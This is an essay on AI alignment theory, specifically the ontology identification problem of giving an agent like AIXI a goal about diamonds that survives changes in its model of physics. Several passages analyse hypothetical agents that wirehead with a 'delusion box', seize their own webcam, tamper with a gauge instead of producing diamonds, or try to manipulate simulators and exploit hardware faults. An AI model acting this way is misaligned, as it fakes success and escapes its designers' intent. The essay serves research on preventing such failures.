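The words "any number of neutrons" make every isotope of carbon count, which a nineteenth-century programmer would not have known to specify. Most carbon atoms have six neutrons. Carbon-14 has eight, which makes it heavier, but it forms the same kinds of bonds. Arbital asks what would happen to a diamond maximiser that discovered nuclear physics only after someone had given it its goal. The agent would find that several kinds of atom fit its single category of carbon, and its old utility function doesn't specify which of them to count. Like the shopper sent to buy vitamin B, it can't settle the matter by learning more chemistry.

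Chemists have also changed how they define an element. In 1869 Dmitri Mendeleev, who devised the periodic table, identified elements by their atomic weight. He wrote that atomic weight "does not belong to coal or to the diamond but rather to carbon" (quoted in Weisberg, Needham and Hendry, 2026, *Notes to Philosophy of Chemistry*). An agent built on that definition would have had good reason to reject carbon-14, which is about a sixth heavier than ordinary carbon. Around 1913 Frederick Soddy concluded that several substances with different atomic weights were chemically the same element, and he named them isotopes (Le Moyne College, *Elements and Atoms*). Chemists came to identify elements by their number of protons.

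They had good reasons, because the number of protons largely determines how an atom bonds. But the new evidence didn't force them to keep the old word for the wider group. *What is a chemical element?* (2017), an article in a journal for science teachers, still argues that different isotopes should count as different elements because each has its own physical and chemical properties. Someone who accepted this would have to say which isotope the diamond maximiser was meant to use.

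Whether carbon-14 counts as carbon would barely change what the agent builds. Unstable isotopes decay into different elements, according to Encyclopedia Britannica, and carbon-14 turns into nitrogen with a half-life of about 5,730 years. An atom in a stone made only of carbon-14 would score only while it and its four neighbours were all still carbon, which is about 1,650 years on average. Carbon-12, the common isotope, is stable. It also beats carbon-13, the other stable isotope, because a kilogram of it contains about 8 per cent more atoms. The agent would therefore make its diamonds out of carbon-12 whether or not carbon-14 counted.

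The ruling would matter if it let the agent count something easier to produce as diamond. Suppose its early model sorted atoms only by how they bond, and so grouped carbon with silicon. When the agent learned the difference, it might decide that its goal had always covered both. A rocky planet has much more silicon than carbon, so the agent could make silicon crystal there instead of diamond and consider its goal met.

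### Are chimpanzees persons?

Arbital compares the carbon-14 question with one about animals. People are used to caring about whole human minds. Then they learn that minds have parts, and that some creatures have many of those parts but not all. Chimpanzee brains have a similar layout to human ones but smaller frontal cortexes, and chimpanzees can't use recursive language, in which phrases nest inside other phrases. Even if everyone agreed on all these facts, it would remain open whether a chimpanzee is a person, in the sense of something people should care about a great deal.

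Someone who redefined "person" in terms of brain regions and mental abilities would also be deciding whether chimpanzees are people, intentionally or not, because any list of required parts either includes chimpanzees or excludes them. The Arbital entry calls the diamond maximiser's problem with carbon-14 "exactly analogous". Utility rebinding, which means redefining the terms of a utility function to fit a new ontology, can therefore involve a value judgement. Arbital adds that an agent's reasons for drawing such a line could become arbitrarily complicated, given how much people consider when deciding whether chimpanzees are people.

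"Exactly" seems too strong. A person deciding about chimpanzees has other values to consult, such as a dislike of suffering or a respect for intelligence. A diamond maximiser cares only about diamond, so it has nothing to consult once the meaning of diamond is in doubt, and its decision might be closer to a coin toss than to moral reflection. Arbital half concedes this by saying that we can't guess what considerations the agent would use without knowing more about it.

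People also use the categories "carbon" and "person" for different purposes. Yudkowsky discussed this kind of difference in 2008 in *Unnatural Categories*. An imaginary reader there defends "blegg", a made-up category for purple, egg-shaped, furry objects, as natural because anyone who wants to predict what such objects are like has to draw much the same boundary. In harder cases, such as whether somebody is still alive, people draw the boundary mainly because it matters to their utility function which side a thing falls on, according to the summary that MinibearRex reposted in *[SEQ RERUN] Unnatural Categories*. "Person" is closer to this second kind, while carbon is much more like the first, because we can predict how an atom will bond from its six protons, whatever anybody wants from it.

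The consequences may differ even more. Whether carbon-14 counts makes almost no difference to a diamond maximiser. But an agent told to create as many persons as possible would make whatever qualified and took the fewest resources, so the line between persons and other minds would determine nearly everything it made.

### Does diamond carry values after all?

If a value judgement is a choice that the facts leave open, defining diamond involves a few. Somebody has to choose which isotopes and lattices count, how close atoms must be to count as bonded, and whose clock to use. Calling diamond a value-free target is therefore too strong, and some of its exactness comes from Yudkowsky having already made several of these choices.

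These choices are easy to make, though. Four words dealt with the isotopes, and a number would deal with the bonds. The people who want diamond can also accept almost any precise definition of it, which isn't true of definitions of a person. Even with a dozen such choices spelled out, the description of diamond would be far shorter than any plausible account of what humans value. So if a diamond maximiser is still hard to build once all these choices are made, the complexity of human values isn't the reason.

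The harder cases are those nobody can settle in advance. A programmer in 1869 could not have added "any number of neutrons", and a programmer today may be leaving out a similar phrase. Arbital suggests splitting the problem in two. The formal part is to work out how to redefine carbon in nuclear terms if carbon-12 were the only isotope, or how to ensure that the goal at least covers carbon-12. The other part is to give the agent some way to recognise doubtful cases and ask people about them.

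The split is useful, but the two parts may not be fully separate. Any two carbon atoms differ in some way, such as where they are or how fast they are vibrating, and an agent that asked about every difference would never make a diamond. It needs a rule for which differences to ask about, and that rule already contains some idea of what its makers care about. The formal part doesn't have this difficulty. Even if carbon had only one isotope and there were nothing to judge, the programmer would still have to make a goal about carbon refer to the right nuclei in the agent's model.

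## Why can an ideal agent with unlimited computing power not simply be told to make diamonds?

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter first described in 2000, is an exact description of an agent that can learn about an unknown world and act well in it, given unlimited computing power. If a programmer could give AIXI the goal of making diamond, the unreflective version of the problem would be close to solved. But AIXI pursues a reward that it receives as part of its input, and nobody knows how to replace that reward with an amount of diamond.

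Like MIRI, Hutter held in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) that some problems, such as driving a car, would still lack even an exact definition if computing power were unlimited. He offered AIXI as a way to define such problems exactly.

### How AIXI works

AIXI interacts with the world in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action, such as moving a limb, and then receives an observation, such as a camera image, and a number called the reward. For an agent that plays chess, the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 the rest of the time.

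AIXI's hypotheses about the world are computer programs. Each program takes the agent's actions as input and outputs the observations and rewards that would follow. AIXI uses them like this:

1. It considers every possible program of this kind.
2. It gives each program a weight of 2 to the minus its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight.
3. It discards any program whose output disagrees with what it has actually received.
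4. It averages the future reward that the remaining programs predict, according to their weights, and takes the action with the highest average.

Suppose only three programs remain, with lengths of 10, 12 and 13 bits. Their weights are in the ratio 8 : 2 : 1, or about 73, 18 and 9 per cent. AIXI can press a lever or leave it alone. The shortest program predicts a reward of 1 for pressing and 0 for leaving it, and the others predict the opposite. Pressing has an expected reward of 0.73 and leaving it 0.27, so AIXI presses. If no reward arrives, AIXI discards the shortest program, and the weights of the other two become 67 and 33 per cent.

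The real agent plans over its whole lifetime instead of one step. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, wrote its rule in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

- k is the current cycle and m is the last one in the agent's lifetime.
- a, o and r are the action, observation and reward in a cycle.
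- q is a program and ℓ(q) is its length in bits.
- U is a universal machine, which can run any program.
- The condition under the last sum selects the programs that output exactly this sequence of observations and rewards when they receive these actions. The sequence includes the past, so programs that have already mispredicted drop out.
- The square bracket adds up the rewards from now until the end.
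- Each "max" stands for the agent choosing its best action in a future cycle, and the sum after it averages over what the agent might then receive. "Arg max" means the action that achieves the maximum.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls AIXI optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable worlds, with simpler worlds given more weight. AIXI still won't earn the most reward in every world, since a simpler agent may happen to suit a particular world better.

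No computer can run AIXI, even in principle, because its rule refers to infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. The finite version, AIXI-tl, considers only programs that are at most *l* bits long and run for at most time *t*. Hutter applied these limits to the agent's candidate policies, while Arbital applies them to the agent's hypotheses about the world. I follow Arbital because the difficulty in specifying a diamond goal arises in the hypotheses. AIXI-tl's computing time is of the order of *t* × 2^*l*, which is far too long in practice but allowed on Yudkowsky's imaginary computer.

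### Why "reward" cannot become "number of diamonds"

In AIXI's formula, the bracket containing the rewards is outside the sum over programs, so the agent can score a possible future using only the inputs it would receive. The programs determine how likely those inputs are, but the score doesn't depend on what happens inside them.

A goal about diamond needs something else. The programmer would have to remove the bracket and put a new function D inside the sum:

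$$\sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)}\, D(q,\, a_1..a_m)$$

where D is the amount of diamond in the world that program q describes if the agent takes those actions. Nothing is wrong with this as mathematics, and an agent that used it would take the actions with the highest expected amount of diamond. The trouble is that nobody can write D.

The programmer doesn't know how AIXI's programs represent the world, which Arbital calls the problem of unknown representation. The meaning of a program's output is known because AIXI compares it bit by bit with the webcam signal, but nothing similar fixes the meaning of the steps in between. A program might contain a model of the room that is accurate down to the atom, but the programmer doesn't know what format the model uses or where in the program to look for carbon. Hutter remarked that any ontology AIXI has is implicit in its programs.

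Two programs can predict the same webcam signal in very different ways. Suppose the webcam shows a diamond on a table. One program simulates the room: it tracks the atoms in the diamond and the table, works out how light bounces off them, and outputs the image that reaches the camera. If we knew how it stored atoms, we could count the ones with four carbon neighbours.

The other program, in an example from Arbital, simulates a large universe rather than simulating the room directly. A superintelligent civilisation evolves in that universe and has a reason to predict the webcam's next bits. To get a diamond count from this program, D would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilisation, decode its thoughts, and find whichever concept comes closest to "diamond". D would then depend on the civilisation having worked out how much diamond there was outside its own universe, because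 any diamonds inside it would be the wrong ones to count.

These programs make the same predictions, so AIXI cannot use predictions to tell them apart. A rule written for the first program would return nonsense for the second, but D has to work for every program to which AIXI might give significant weight.

We can't assume that AIXI would give the second program negligible weight. A program that is 20 bits longer gets about a millionth of the weight, so if the strange programs were always longer, D might only have to work for the shortest few programs. But nobody has shown that they are always longer. A strange program doesn't have to describe the civilisation, only the laws of a universe where one evolves and a way to find it. Even if the shortest program did simulate the room, the problem of representation would remain.

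More computing power doesn't solve this either. The computer could run every program and record every step, or even try every possible D, but it would still need a standard for judging whether a given D was correctly counting diamonds. Without one, a sufficiently contrived translation can find any number of diamonds in any program.

An agent that pursues reward may not need hypotheses about what it will observe. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes a universal agent whose hypotheses predict its future reward directly from its history. That could be enough to act well, but a programmer looking for a representation of diamonds would have even less to search.

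The difficulty arises only when the agent's hypotheses can be any program. Yudkowsky's AIXI-atomic avoids it by considering only universes made of classical atoms in a known format, and other proposals restrict the agent to models that people can read. Both approaches give up some of the generality that makes AIXI attractive.

### Why a goal about inputs is not enough

A programmer might instead define the goal in terms of AIXI's inputs, whose format is known. A supervisor could send a reward for each new diamond, or the utility function could count the diamonds visible through the webcam.

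A reward signal works well for games. Hutter reported that an approximation of AIXI learned to play tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple kind of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. The software that runs a game computes the score and can pass it to the agent, and the designers only want the agent to raise that score. De Blanc's objection applies to diamonds because the designers want to change something outside the signal.

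A short proof shows that no goal about inputs can be the same as a goal about diamond. Take two worlds, A and B, that give the agent exactly the same sequence of observations, *o*, including any rewards. In A, the webcam faces a heap of diamonds. In B, it faces a screen showing a film of that heap, and there are no diamonds anywhere. So D(A) > D(B). But a utility function *u* over observations depends only on *o*, which means that

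$$u(A) = u(o) = u(B).$$

A diamond maximiser has to rank A above B, which *u* cannot do. The proof applies to every function of the observations, however complicated, and regardless of the agent's computing power. Better sensors would rule out some such pairs of worlds, but others remain as long as diamonds can exist where the sensors can't detect them.

The proof only shows that the agent is indifferent between A and B. It will choose the film if that is easier or more reliable than making diamonds, which it probably is. Arbital describes an AIXI whose goal is to see pictures of diamonds. It builds a helper that seizes its webcam and shows it as many pictures as it likes, without making any diamonds.

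In 2011, the AI researchers Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave a more formal version of this argument. They imagined a "delusion box", a device between the world and the agent that changes the agent's observations in any way the agent chooses. Rewards range from 0 to 1. An agent that uses the box can set its reward to 1 for ever, so the only question is how sure it must be that the box exists. If p is the probability of a box and r̄ is the average reward for honest work when there is one, the agent will use the box at the latest when

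$$p > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}.$$

If honest work brings an average reward of 0.5, the agent will use the box once it is more than 67 per cent sure that the box exists. If the average is 0.9, it must be more than 91 per cent sure. Raising the reward for honest work only delays the agent's use of the box, because it can keep exploring until it is sure enough.

Ring and Orseau argued that an agent with a fixed goal about its observations would also use the box. It would have to replace its observations with ones that satisfy the goal, so it could no longer see the world. An agent that pursues reward can fake the reward and leave the rest of its view intact. Of the agents they studied, only the one that seeks knowledge didn't keep using the box, because it learns nothing about the world from a fake signal. That design doesn't help someone who wants diamonds, because the agent pursues knowledge instead.

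Hutter (2012) thought that AIXI would probably not tamper with its own reward, which he compared to taking drugs, because AIXI would die and lose the reward it could have earned later. His argument depends on tampering being dangerous, so it does not apply to the unreflective version of the diamond problem, in which nothing can damage the agent's computer.

### Including the agent's actions

The proof about A and B leaves open a less obvious kind of goal. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) define utility over the agent's whole history of actions and observations. They consider this the main advantage over reward, because a goal that takes actions into account can prevent an agent from deluding itself. For example, a picture of diamonds is good evidence of diamonds if the agent has just spent a year running a diamond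 press, but is no evidence if the agent has just hung a screen in front of its camera.

Write *h* for the history. The programmer could then set

$$u(h) = \mathbb{E}[D \mid h],$$

the amount of diamond that the agent should expect to exist, given everything it has done and seen. Two worlds with the same history still get the same score, so *u* doesn't measure the actual amount of diamond. But an agent that chooses the plan with the highest expected *u* also chooses the plan with the highest expected D, because averaging the estimates over all possible histories gives the overall average. For choosing what to do, a good estimate is enough.

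To compute this *u*, the agent needs to know how much diamond each of its hypotheses contains, which again requires the function D. AIXI's access to only its inputs does not fully explain the problem, since human beings also learn about diamonds only through their senses and can still care about the diamonds.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI from rewards to a wide class of utility functions over histories. Part of the motive is safety, since an agent that maximises reward might seek power at its creators' expense whatever they chose to reward. A programmer who had a suitable function of the history could use it as the agent's goal, but the theory doesn't provide one for diamonds.

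### Hibbard's model-based utility functions

Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* proposed getting such a function by having the agent calculate utility from the state of its learned model. He compared this with how he thought about his dogs. He couldn't see them, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen, and he judged how happy they were from that belief.

Hibbard replaced AIXI's enormous collection of programs with the single most probable model, q₀. His preferred models list a set of variables and give rules for how each one changes, possibly with some randomness. If *z* is a possible history of the model's internal variables, the utility of the agent's own history *h* is

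$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q_0)\, u_{q_0}(h, z).$$

The agent scores each way *z* that the hidden parts of the world might have gone, and weights the score by how likely *z* is. For a diamond goal, the score would be the amount of diamond in *z*.

He tested the idea on a toy world with three on-off variables. They normally repeat a seven-step pattern, but at each step there is a 1 per cent chance that one of them takes the wrong value. The agent sees two of the variables and can overwrite what it sees, which gives it a delusion box. It scores 1 whenever its action matches the third, unseen variable.

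The agent can infer that a hidden third variable exists, because two on-off variables have only four combinations, too few to track a seven-step pattern. The hidden variable always copies the value that one of the visible variables had a step earlier, so an agent that keeps watching can match it every time. If the agent uses the box to overwrite its inputs for one step, its next guess will be right only 99 per cent of the time, and more blind steps make its guesses worse. The agent's model predicts this, so the agent leaves the box alone. In another of Hibbard's examples, self-delusion would lower the agent's average score from 0.875 to 0.5.

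The agent needs no special rule against deluding itself. It avoids the box because a false picture of the world would make it worse at achieving something it values in the world itself. Likewise, an agent whose utility depended on the diamonds in its model would not expect a film of diamonds to add any. Hibbard said he had shown this only by example and had not proved it for a broad class of agents.

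### What the model has to be like

The argument works only if the toy world is random. In a world without randomness, an agent that had learned an accurate model could predict everything, so it would have no more reason to keep watching and would be indifferent to the delusion box. This may be harmless while the model is right, but the agent would not notice if the model was wrong.

An agent also needs an accurate model to avoid ordinary mistakes. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. Hibbard thought that agents with bad models would fail in much simpler ways than self-delusion. This is true, but a diamond maximiser has to avoid both kinds of failure.

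The programmer also has to know something about the world in advance. In a game like chess, the programmer can write the model and the goal together. Hibbard thought a model-based goal was impossible if nothing was known about the environment. In the physical world, which lies between these extremes, the programmer supplies a specification, such as a description or some pictures, and the agent looks for a matching part of its learned model. His example is a goal about the health of a man called John Smith, whom the programmer might identify by name, address and photograph.

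In the toy world, the specification was "the environment variable that is not observed", and it worked because there was exactly one such variable. The agent would have had no goal if there were none, and no way to choose between them if there were two. The model was also small enough for Hibbard to check with a short program, which tried 1,458 candidate sets of rules and found that only one fitted the pattern, apart from a version that swapped the order of two terms.

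A match could go wrong in far more places in a model of the physical world. Suppose a laboratory has a gauge that shows how much diamond is in its store, and the gauge has always been accurate. The agent's model will probably contain one variable for the diamond and another for the reading, and the two will always have agreed in its experience. If the specification matches the reading, the agent will tamper with the gauge. Its model will be accurate and it will know that the store is empty, but its goal will depend only on the reading. Model-based utility gives the agent no reason to deceive itself about whatever its goal refers to, but the designers still have to make that goal refer to diamond.

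Hibbard assumed that the utility function would include algorithms for the matching and pointed to research on recognising people and objects, but he didn't explain how to do the matching. For a diamond maximiser, a complete version of those algorithms would be the missing function D, at least for the kinds of models the agent might learn. His proposal still makes the search easier by replacing arbitrary programs with models made of variables.

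Hibbard also expected agents in the real world to keep learning, so an agent could find the right variable for diamond and later replace the model that contains it. He noted that the match between goal and model might then have to change, but he gave no rule for deciding whether the new match still meant the same thing.

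## What happens when the agent discovers physics its goal did not mention?

A programmer could avoid having to search a learned model for diamonds by choosing the format of the agent's models in advance. Arbital describes an agent built this way, called AIXI-atomic, which considers only universes made of indivisible classical atoms. The programmer knows exactly how every hypothesis represents carbon, but the agent still fails because none of its hypotheses match actual physics.

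### Building AIXI-atomic

The programmer in this story understands atoms and chemical bonds but has never heard of nuclei. In the agent's models, each atom is a record with a number for its element and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. Carbon is number 6, so an atom inside a diamond is a record numbered 6 whose list contains exactly four other records numbered 6. The utility function counts these records in a simulated universe. A competent programmer could write it in an afternoon, unlike the function D for AIXI, which nobody could write.

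The rest of the agent is like AIXI, with a smaller set of hypotheses:

1. It considers every simulated universe of classical atoms, up to some limit on length and running time, and gives each a probability.
2. It works out what the webcam in each universe would show, and adjusts the probabilities when the real images arrive.
3. For each possible action, it runs the universes forward and counts the diamond atoms at every tick of the clock until some finite end date. It assumes that it will keep learning and choosing in the same way.
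4. It takes the action with the highest average count, weighted by the probabilities.

One of Arbital's two assumptions so far is that the programmer has patched the rules of classical physics, however clumsily, to match everything anyone had observed at the time. The patches are needed because classical physics doesn't fit even some everyday facts. For example, it implies that a hot object should give off unlimited energy at short wavelengths, a failure known as the ultraviolet catastrophe.

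The other assumption concerns the agent's place in the world. A list of atoms doesn't show which of them make up the agent's webcam, or how light hitting the webcam becomes data. AIXI-atomic doesn't have to work this out, because every universe it considers contains exactly one enormously powerful computer, and a fixed function converts the simulated light at the webcam into the data the agent would receive.

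AIXI-atomic avoids most of the problem of naturalised induction because its computer is outside ordinary physics. Soares illustrates one difficulty it avoids with a predictor that considers only programs running for at most *t* steps per turn. The predictor has to run many such programs, so it needs more than *t* steps itself, and so does any program that simulates a universe containing it. The predictor would therefore give zero probability to its own existence.

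### Running it in our universe

Suppose we run this agent, which assumes the physics of about 1900, on a single indestructible computer in the real universe. At first it would probably do well, and it might pass every test. The simplest atomic universe that predicts the webcam images would contain a laboratory much like the real one, and the number of type-6 objects with four type-6 neighbours would roughly match the amount of real diamond.

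Then the agent sees the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics. None of its hypotheses contains a nucleus, so the simple atomic universes make wrong predictions and lose probability. But a computer made of classical atoms can simulate other kinds of physics. According to Arbital, the simplest remaining hypothesis would probably be a universe of atoms containing a gigantic computer that simulates quantum physics and controls the webcam's input.

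The computer would have to be very large. The straightforward way to simulate 300 quantum particles with two possible states each is to store 2³⁰⁰ numbers, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, while the visible universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. If the agent judges simplicity by length of description, as AIXI does, size alone counts for little. (If the limit on running time ruled out such a computer, every hypothesis might eventually fail, and the agent would have no basis for choosing anything.)

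According to this hypothesis, the diamonds in our laboratories are patterns in a computer's memory. They contain no type-6 objects, so they score nothing. The agent instead tries to make diamonds in the world outside the simulation, which doesn't require it to make any of ours. Arbital says it isn't obvious what the agent would do. It might send signals to persuade whoever runs the computer to make diamonds, or look for a fault that would let it affect the hardware. If the imagined computer stored each 1 by bonding a carbon atom to four others, the agent would try to fill the simulation with 1s.

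Other agents would fail more visibly. Wei Dai's 2012 post *Ontological Crisis in Humans* describes a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. A prankster replaces its model of everyday objects with one based on particle physics. The robot's utility function takes a list of objects with shapes and colours as input, so it produces an error and the robot crashes. AIXI-atomic keeps pursuing its goal, and its programmer gets no error message.

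### Why believing in quarks would not help

Adding nuclear and quantum universes to the agent's hypotheses doesn't solve the problem if the programmer leaves the utility function unchanged. Those universes contain no type-6 objects, so the utility function assigns them all the same score. According to Arbital, the agent would then behave exactly as if it gave those universes zero probability.

Let *p* be the probability of all the universes made of quarks, *c* the constant score they receive, and D(a) the expected amount of diamond from action *a* if the universe is made of atoms. Then

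$$EU(a) = p\,c + (1-p)\,D(a).$$

The first term is the same for every action, so it can't affect the choice. As long as *p* is less than 1, the action with the highest expected utility is the one with the highest D(a), which is also the action that an agent that considers quarks impossible would pick.

Suppose the agent is 99.9 per cent sure that it lives in a universe made of quarks. It can run a diamond factory, which will make 10³⁰ diamonds if it is right and none if the universe is made of atoms. Or it can send a signal, which will produce one diamond if the universe is made of atoms and none otherwise. Counting one point per diamond, the expected scores are:

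| How the agent treats quark universes | Factory | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Zero probability | 0 | 1 |
| Probability 0.999, constant score of 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Probability 0.999, constant score of 5 | 4.995 | 4.996 |
| Probability 0.999, diamonds counted | About 10³⁰ | 0.001 |

The agent sends the signal in every case except the last. It gives up an almost certain 10³⁰ diamonds for a one-in-a-thousand chance of a single diamond, because only that diamond could raise its score.

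Making the atomic universes less likely doesn't help. Under AIXI's rule for weighting programs, a probability of about 0.001 means the atomic explanation is ten bits longer than the quantum one. If it were 1,000 bits longer, its probability would be about 10⁻³⁰¹, and the agent would still send the signal.

The result depends on two conditions. The agent's actions must not change the probability that the universe is made of quarks, which seems a safe assumption because nobody can choose the laws of physics. The two agents must also agree on the relative probabilities of the atomic universes. If both conditions hold, the agents make the same choices despite their different beliefs. The agent that gives all quark universes the same score could understand modern physics and still be indifferent to real diamonds, so its programmer would have to change its values as well as its beliefs.

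### The common-sense response

A chemist who wanted diamonds would still want them after learning about nuclei. She would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, along with its electrons, and that a bond is a pair of shared electrons. Getting an agent to do the same is called the utility rebinding problem.

This looks easy because we already know the answer. A general formula would have to take the old goal, the old model and any new model, and return a new goal. It could look for things in the new model that behave as carbon atoms did in the old one, but nothing will match exactly because the old model was wrong. In the old model, carbon atoms last for ever and bonds are either present or absent. In reality, nuclei can split, fuse or decay, and electrons can be shared to different degrees. The formula must determine which of the old properties matter and how close the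 match has to be. For example, this affects whether carbon-14, which decays, counts as carbon.

Arbital says that nobody has even a candidate formula. That is slightly too strong, given de Blanc's ad hoc method for small models.

In the philosophy thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Pärnpuu (2016) argues that researchers have grouped several problems of different difficulty under one name. Replacing atoms with subatomic particles is a change of granularity, in which the new model describes the same environment in more detail. Some of these changes are simple reductions, where each old category matches one arrangement of new parts. Others are harder because many different arrangements can play the same role, or because the two models have too little in common to compare. Carbon seems to be one of the easier cases. Anyone who knows both theories can write the translation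 in one line, but the programmer of 1900 needed a rule the agent could use to find it without help.

A sufficiently intelligent agent could probably find the right translation, but Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* gives a reason to doubt that it would adopt it unprompted. The entry imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Some of them might despair and say that heat doesn't really exist. This claim includes a value judgement, that only heat with no smaller parts could be worth having, although it sounds like a statement of fact. A person could hold that view without being wrong about physics.

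The entry recommends that if something we value turns out to consist of smaller parts, we by default value the parts in that arrangement just as much, but it doesn't present this as a law that every mind obeys. Someone still confused about warmth might resolve this by ceasing to value it, or by valuing the motion of particles instead. Both outcomes are stable, because a person who had reached either wouldn't want to switch to the other. So wanting to be consistent doesn't determine which one to choose.

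An agent that gives every universe made of quarks the same score has, in effect, stopped valuing diamonds in those universes. It isn't confused, so learning more physics gives it no reason to change. The programmer therefore has to include a rule for rebinding its goal to the new physics from the start.

People can also go back to their earlier feelings when a theory fails. Suppose they had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and had decided that they valued caloric. When the theory proved false, they could apply their original good feelings about warmth to the better theory, without needing to find the closest thing to caloric. The programmer originally wanted diamonds, but AIXI-atomic has only a count of type-6 objects and no earlier feelings about diamonds to go back to.

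The programmer might tell the agent to ask for help whenever its goal stops making sense. But if its description of a programmer also refers to classical atoms, the same discovery could leave it unable to identify a programmer to ask.

### People who despair at atoms

Yudkowsky compared AIXI-atomic's failure to the despair some people feel when they learn that everything is made of atoms and see no room left for love, free will or even people. He suggested that human desires evolved together with particular ways of picturing the world. For example, we feel empathy when we picture another person but not when we picture a cloud of particles, so someone who believes that reality is only particles may conclude that it has no meaning.

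The comparison explains how a value can fail to carry over to a new description of the same thing. It is weak evidence about human psychology, though, and Yudkowsky said only that the two cases were arguably similar. The comments under Wei Dai's post are mixed. One person reported about two weeks of depression after giving up the belief that the universe has a meaning, while another had no trouble eating apples after learning that they were made of atoms.

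Wei Dai suggested that most people cope because they keep an everyday model of the world, made up of themselves, other people and lifeless matter, and use physics only for particular questions. Their values still apply to the everyday model, so they never have to decide which movements of particles count as pain. He thought this was clever but doubted that it would work in a future where somebody might have an enormous number of copies. On this account, people have mostly avoided rebinding their values, so we can learn little from their success about how to do it. AIXI-atomic can't use this approach, because its model of atoms is the only model it has.

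People also tend to have several reasons for what they do. Pärnpuu describes a Christian who loses her faith but still wants to help the poor, now out of an idea of decency. Someone who refuses to steal may dislike dishonesty, fear punishment and remember being robbed, so losing one of these reasons probably won't turn him into a thief. Wei Dai thought that losing faith in God was at most a mild case, because a world of people without gods is still very similar to one with gods. Discovering particle physics changes one's picture of the world much more.

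A person in despair still has the old feelings and can sense that something has gone wrong, so other people may be able to help. AIXI-atomic would act on whatever small probability remained of a universe where its goal applied, without experiencing any such crisis. So people's usual recovery gives us little reason to expect that an agent would recover.

### Don't we know about quantum physics now?

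A programmer today would not make the same mistake as AIXI-atomic's programmer, who worked with the physics of 1900. Arbital accepts this, but points out that people have known about quantum fields for less than a century and may discover something more fundamental. Physicists already know their theories are incomplete, since they have no accepted theory that combines gravity with quantum physics. Like Soares, Arbital concludes that a design should not depend on knowing the final laws. If it does, its builders should at least mark this clearly as an assumption.

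New physics could break the agent's goal even if it made no difference to diamonds. Any new theory has to agree with what chemists have already observed, so it is very likely that diamonds would still be hard and carbon would still form four bonds. In the original story, the discovery of the nucleus didn't change diamonds either, but AIXI-atomic failed because its utility function was defined in terms of a type of object that the better theory didn't contain.

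Even if today's physics is final, the programmer still has to specify how to find atoms in it. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, note that finding atoms in a program that simulates atomic physics is very different from finding them in one that simulates quantum physics. A quantum model doesn't come with a list of atoms and their neighbours, so the programmer would need a function that examined the fields and worked out where the carbon nuclei were and which electrons they shared. Chemists can do something like this for small groups of atoms, but the function would have to give sensible answers for every state an agent might consider.

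### Thinking on several levels

The trouble would also start earlier than the story about new physics suggests. AIXI-atomic can simulate every atom because it has a practically unlimited computer, but a realistic agent couldn't do this even for one diamond. Storing a single byte for each of the roughly 10²² atoms in a one-carat diamond would fill ten billion one-terabyte drives.

A realistic agent would instead use what Arbital calls a multi-level map. It would know that an aeroplane is made of atoms, but would think about wings for aerodynamics, molecules for chemistry and nuclei to design a reactor. It would move between levels as needed and leave most details unspecified.

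The agent might change how it represents diamonds long before it discovers any new physics. Suppose it starts with a list of the atoms in a small diamond. Later it finds that it can store the same information in less memory by recording the stone's shape, the crystal's repeating pattern and the positions of any flaws. The new description no longer lists type-6 objects, so a utility function that counts them would return zero. Arbital therefore predicts that builders will face the ontology identification problem well before their AI starts to revise physics.

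Representing diamond at several levels could also help. If the agent has a general concept of diamond as well as a description of its atoms, the general concept might survive when the atomic description changes, and the agent could link that concept to the new description. The programmer would still have to decide which level the goal refers to. A goal linked to "hard, sparkling stones" might lead the agent to make some other gem, while a goal linked to type-6 objects might again refer to nothing in the agent's new physics.

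According to Arbital, nobody had yet proposed a formal theory of probability for multi-level maps, even for an agent with unlimited computing power. Arbital suggests starting with two levels, perhaps using a half adder, a small circuit that adds two binary digits. The upper level describes the circuit adding 1 and 1 to get 10, while the lower level describes one logic gate producing the 0 and another producing the 1. A useful theory would let an agent reason about the addition while knowing only some of the gates, and revise both levels as evidence arrived.

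In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski questions the assumption that utility must be a function of complete physical worlds. If it is, and the world is made of quarks, a utility function that values beauty has to include a method for detecting beauty in quarks. Demski prefers a framework by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which an agent assigns values directly to events, such as "there is a diamond in the box". An event can be about tables or about quarks, and the framework doesn't require a lowest level of description.

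The values do have to fit together. If an event can happen in two ways, A and B, that exclude each other, its value must be the average of theirs, weighted by probability:

$$U(A \text{ or } B) = \frac{P(A)\,U(A) + P(B)\,U(B)}{P(A) + P(B)}.$$

Suppose an agent values finding a diamond in the box at 10. It then learns that there are two kinds of diamond and that the one in the box has a 90 per cent chance of being the first kind. It could value both kinds at 10, or the first at about 11.1 and the second at 0, since 0.9 × 11.1 is also about 10. The formula allows either choice, so it doesn't determine whether the second kind should count.

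In a review published with Demski's post, the reviewer agrees that the change of ontology is a real problem but says the framework offers only a hint of a solution. A full solution would have to specify the language the agent uses to describe events and how the agent changes the values of those events as it learns. The reviewer also thinks infra-Bayesian physicalism could deal with the problem and keep utility functions, although it has difficulties of its own.

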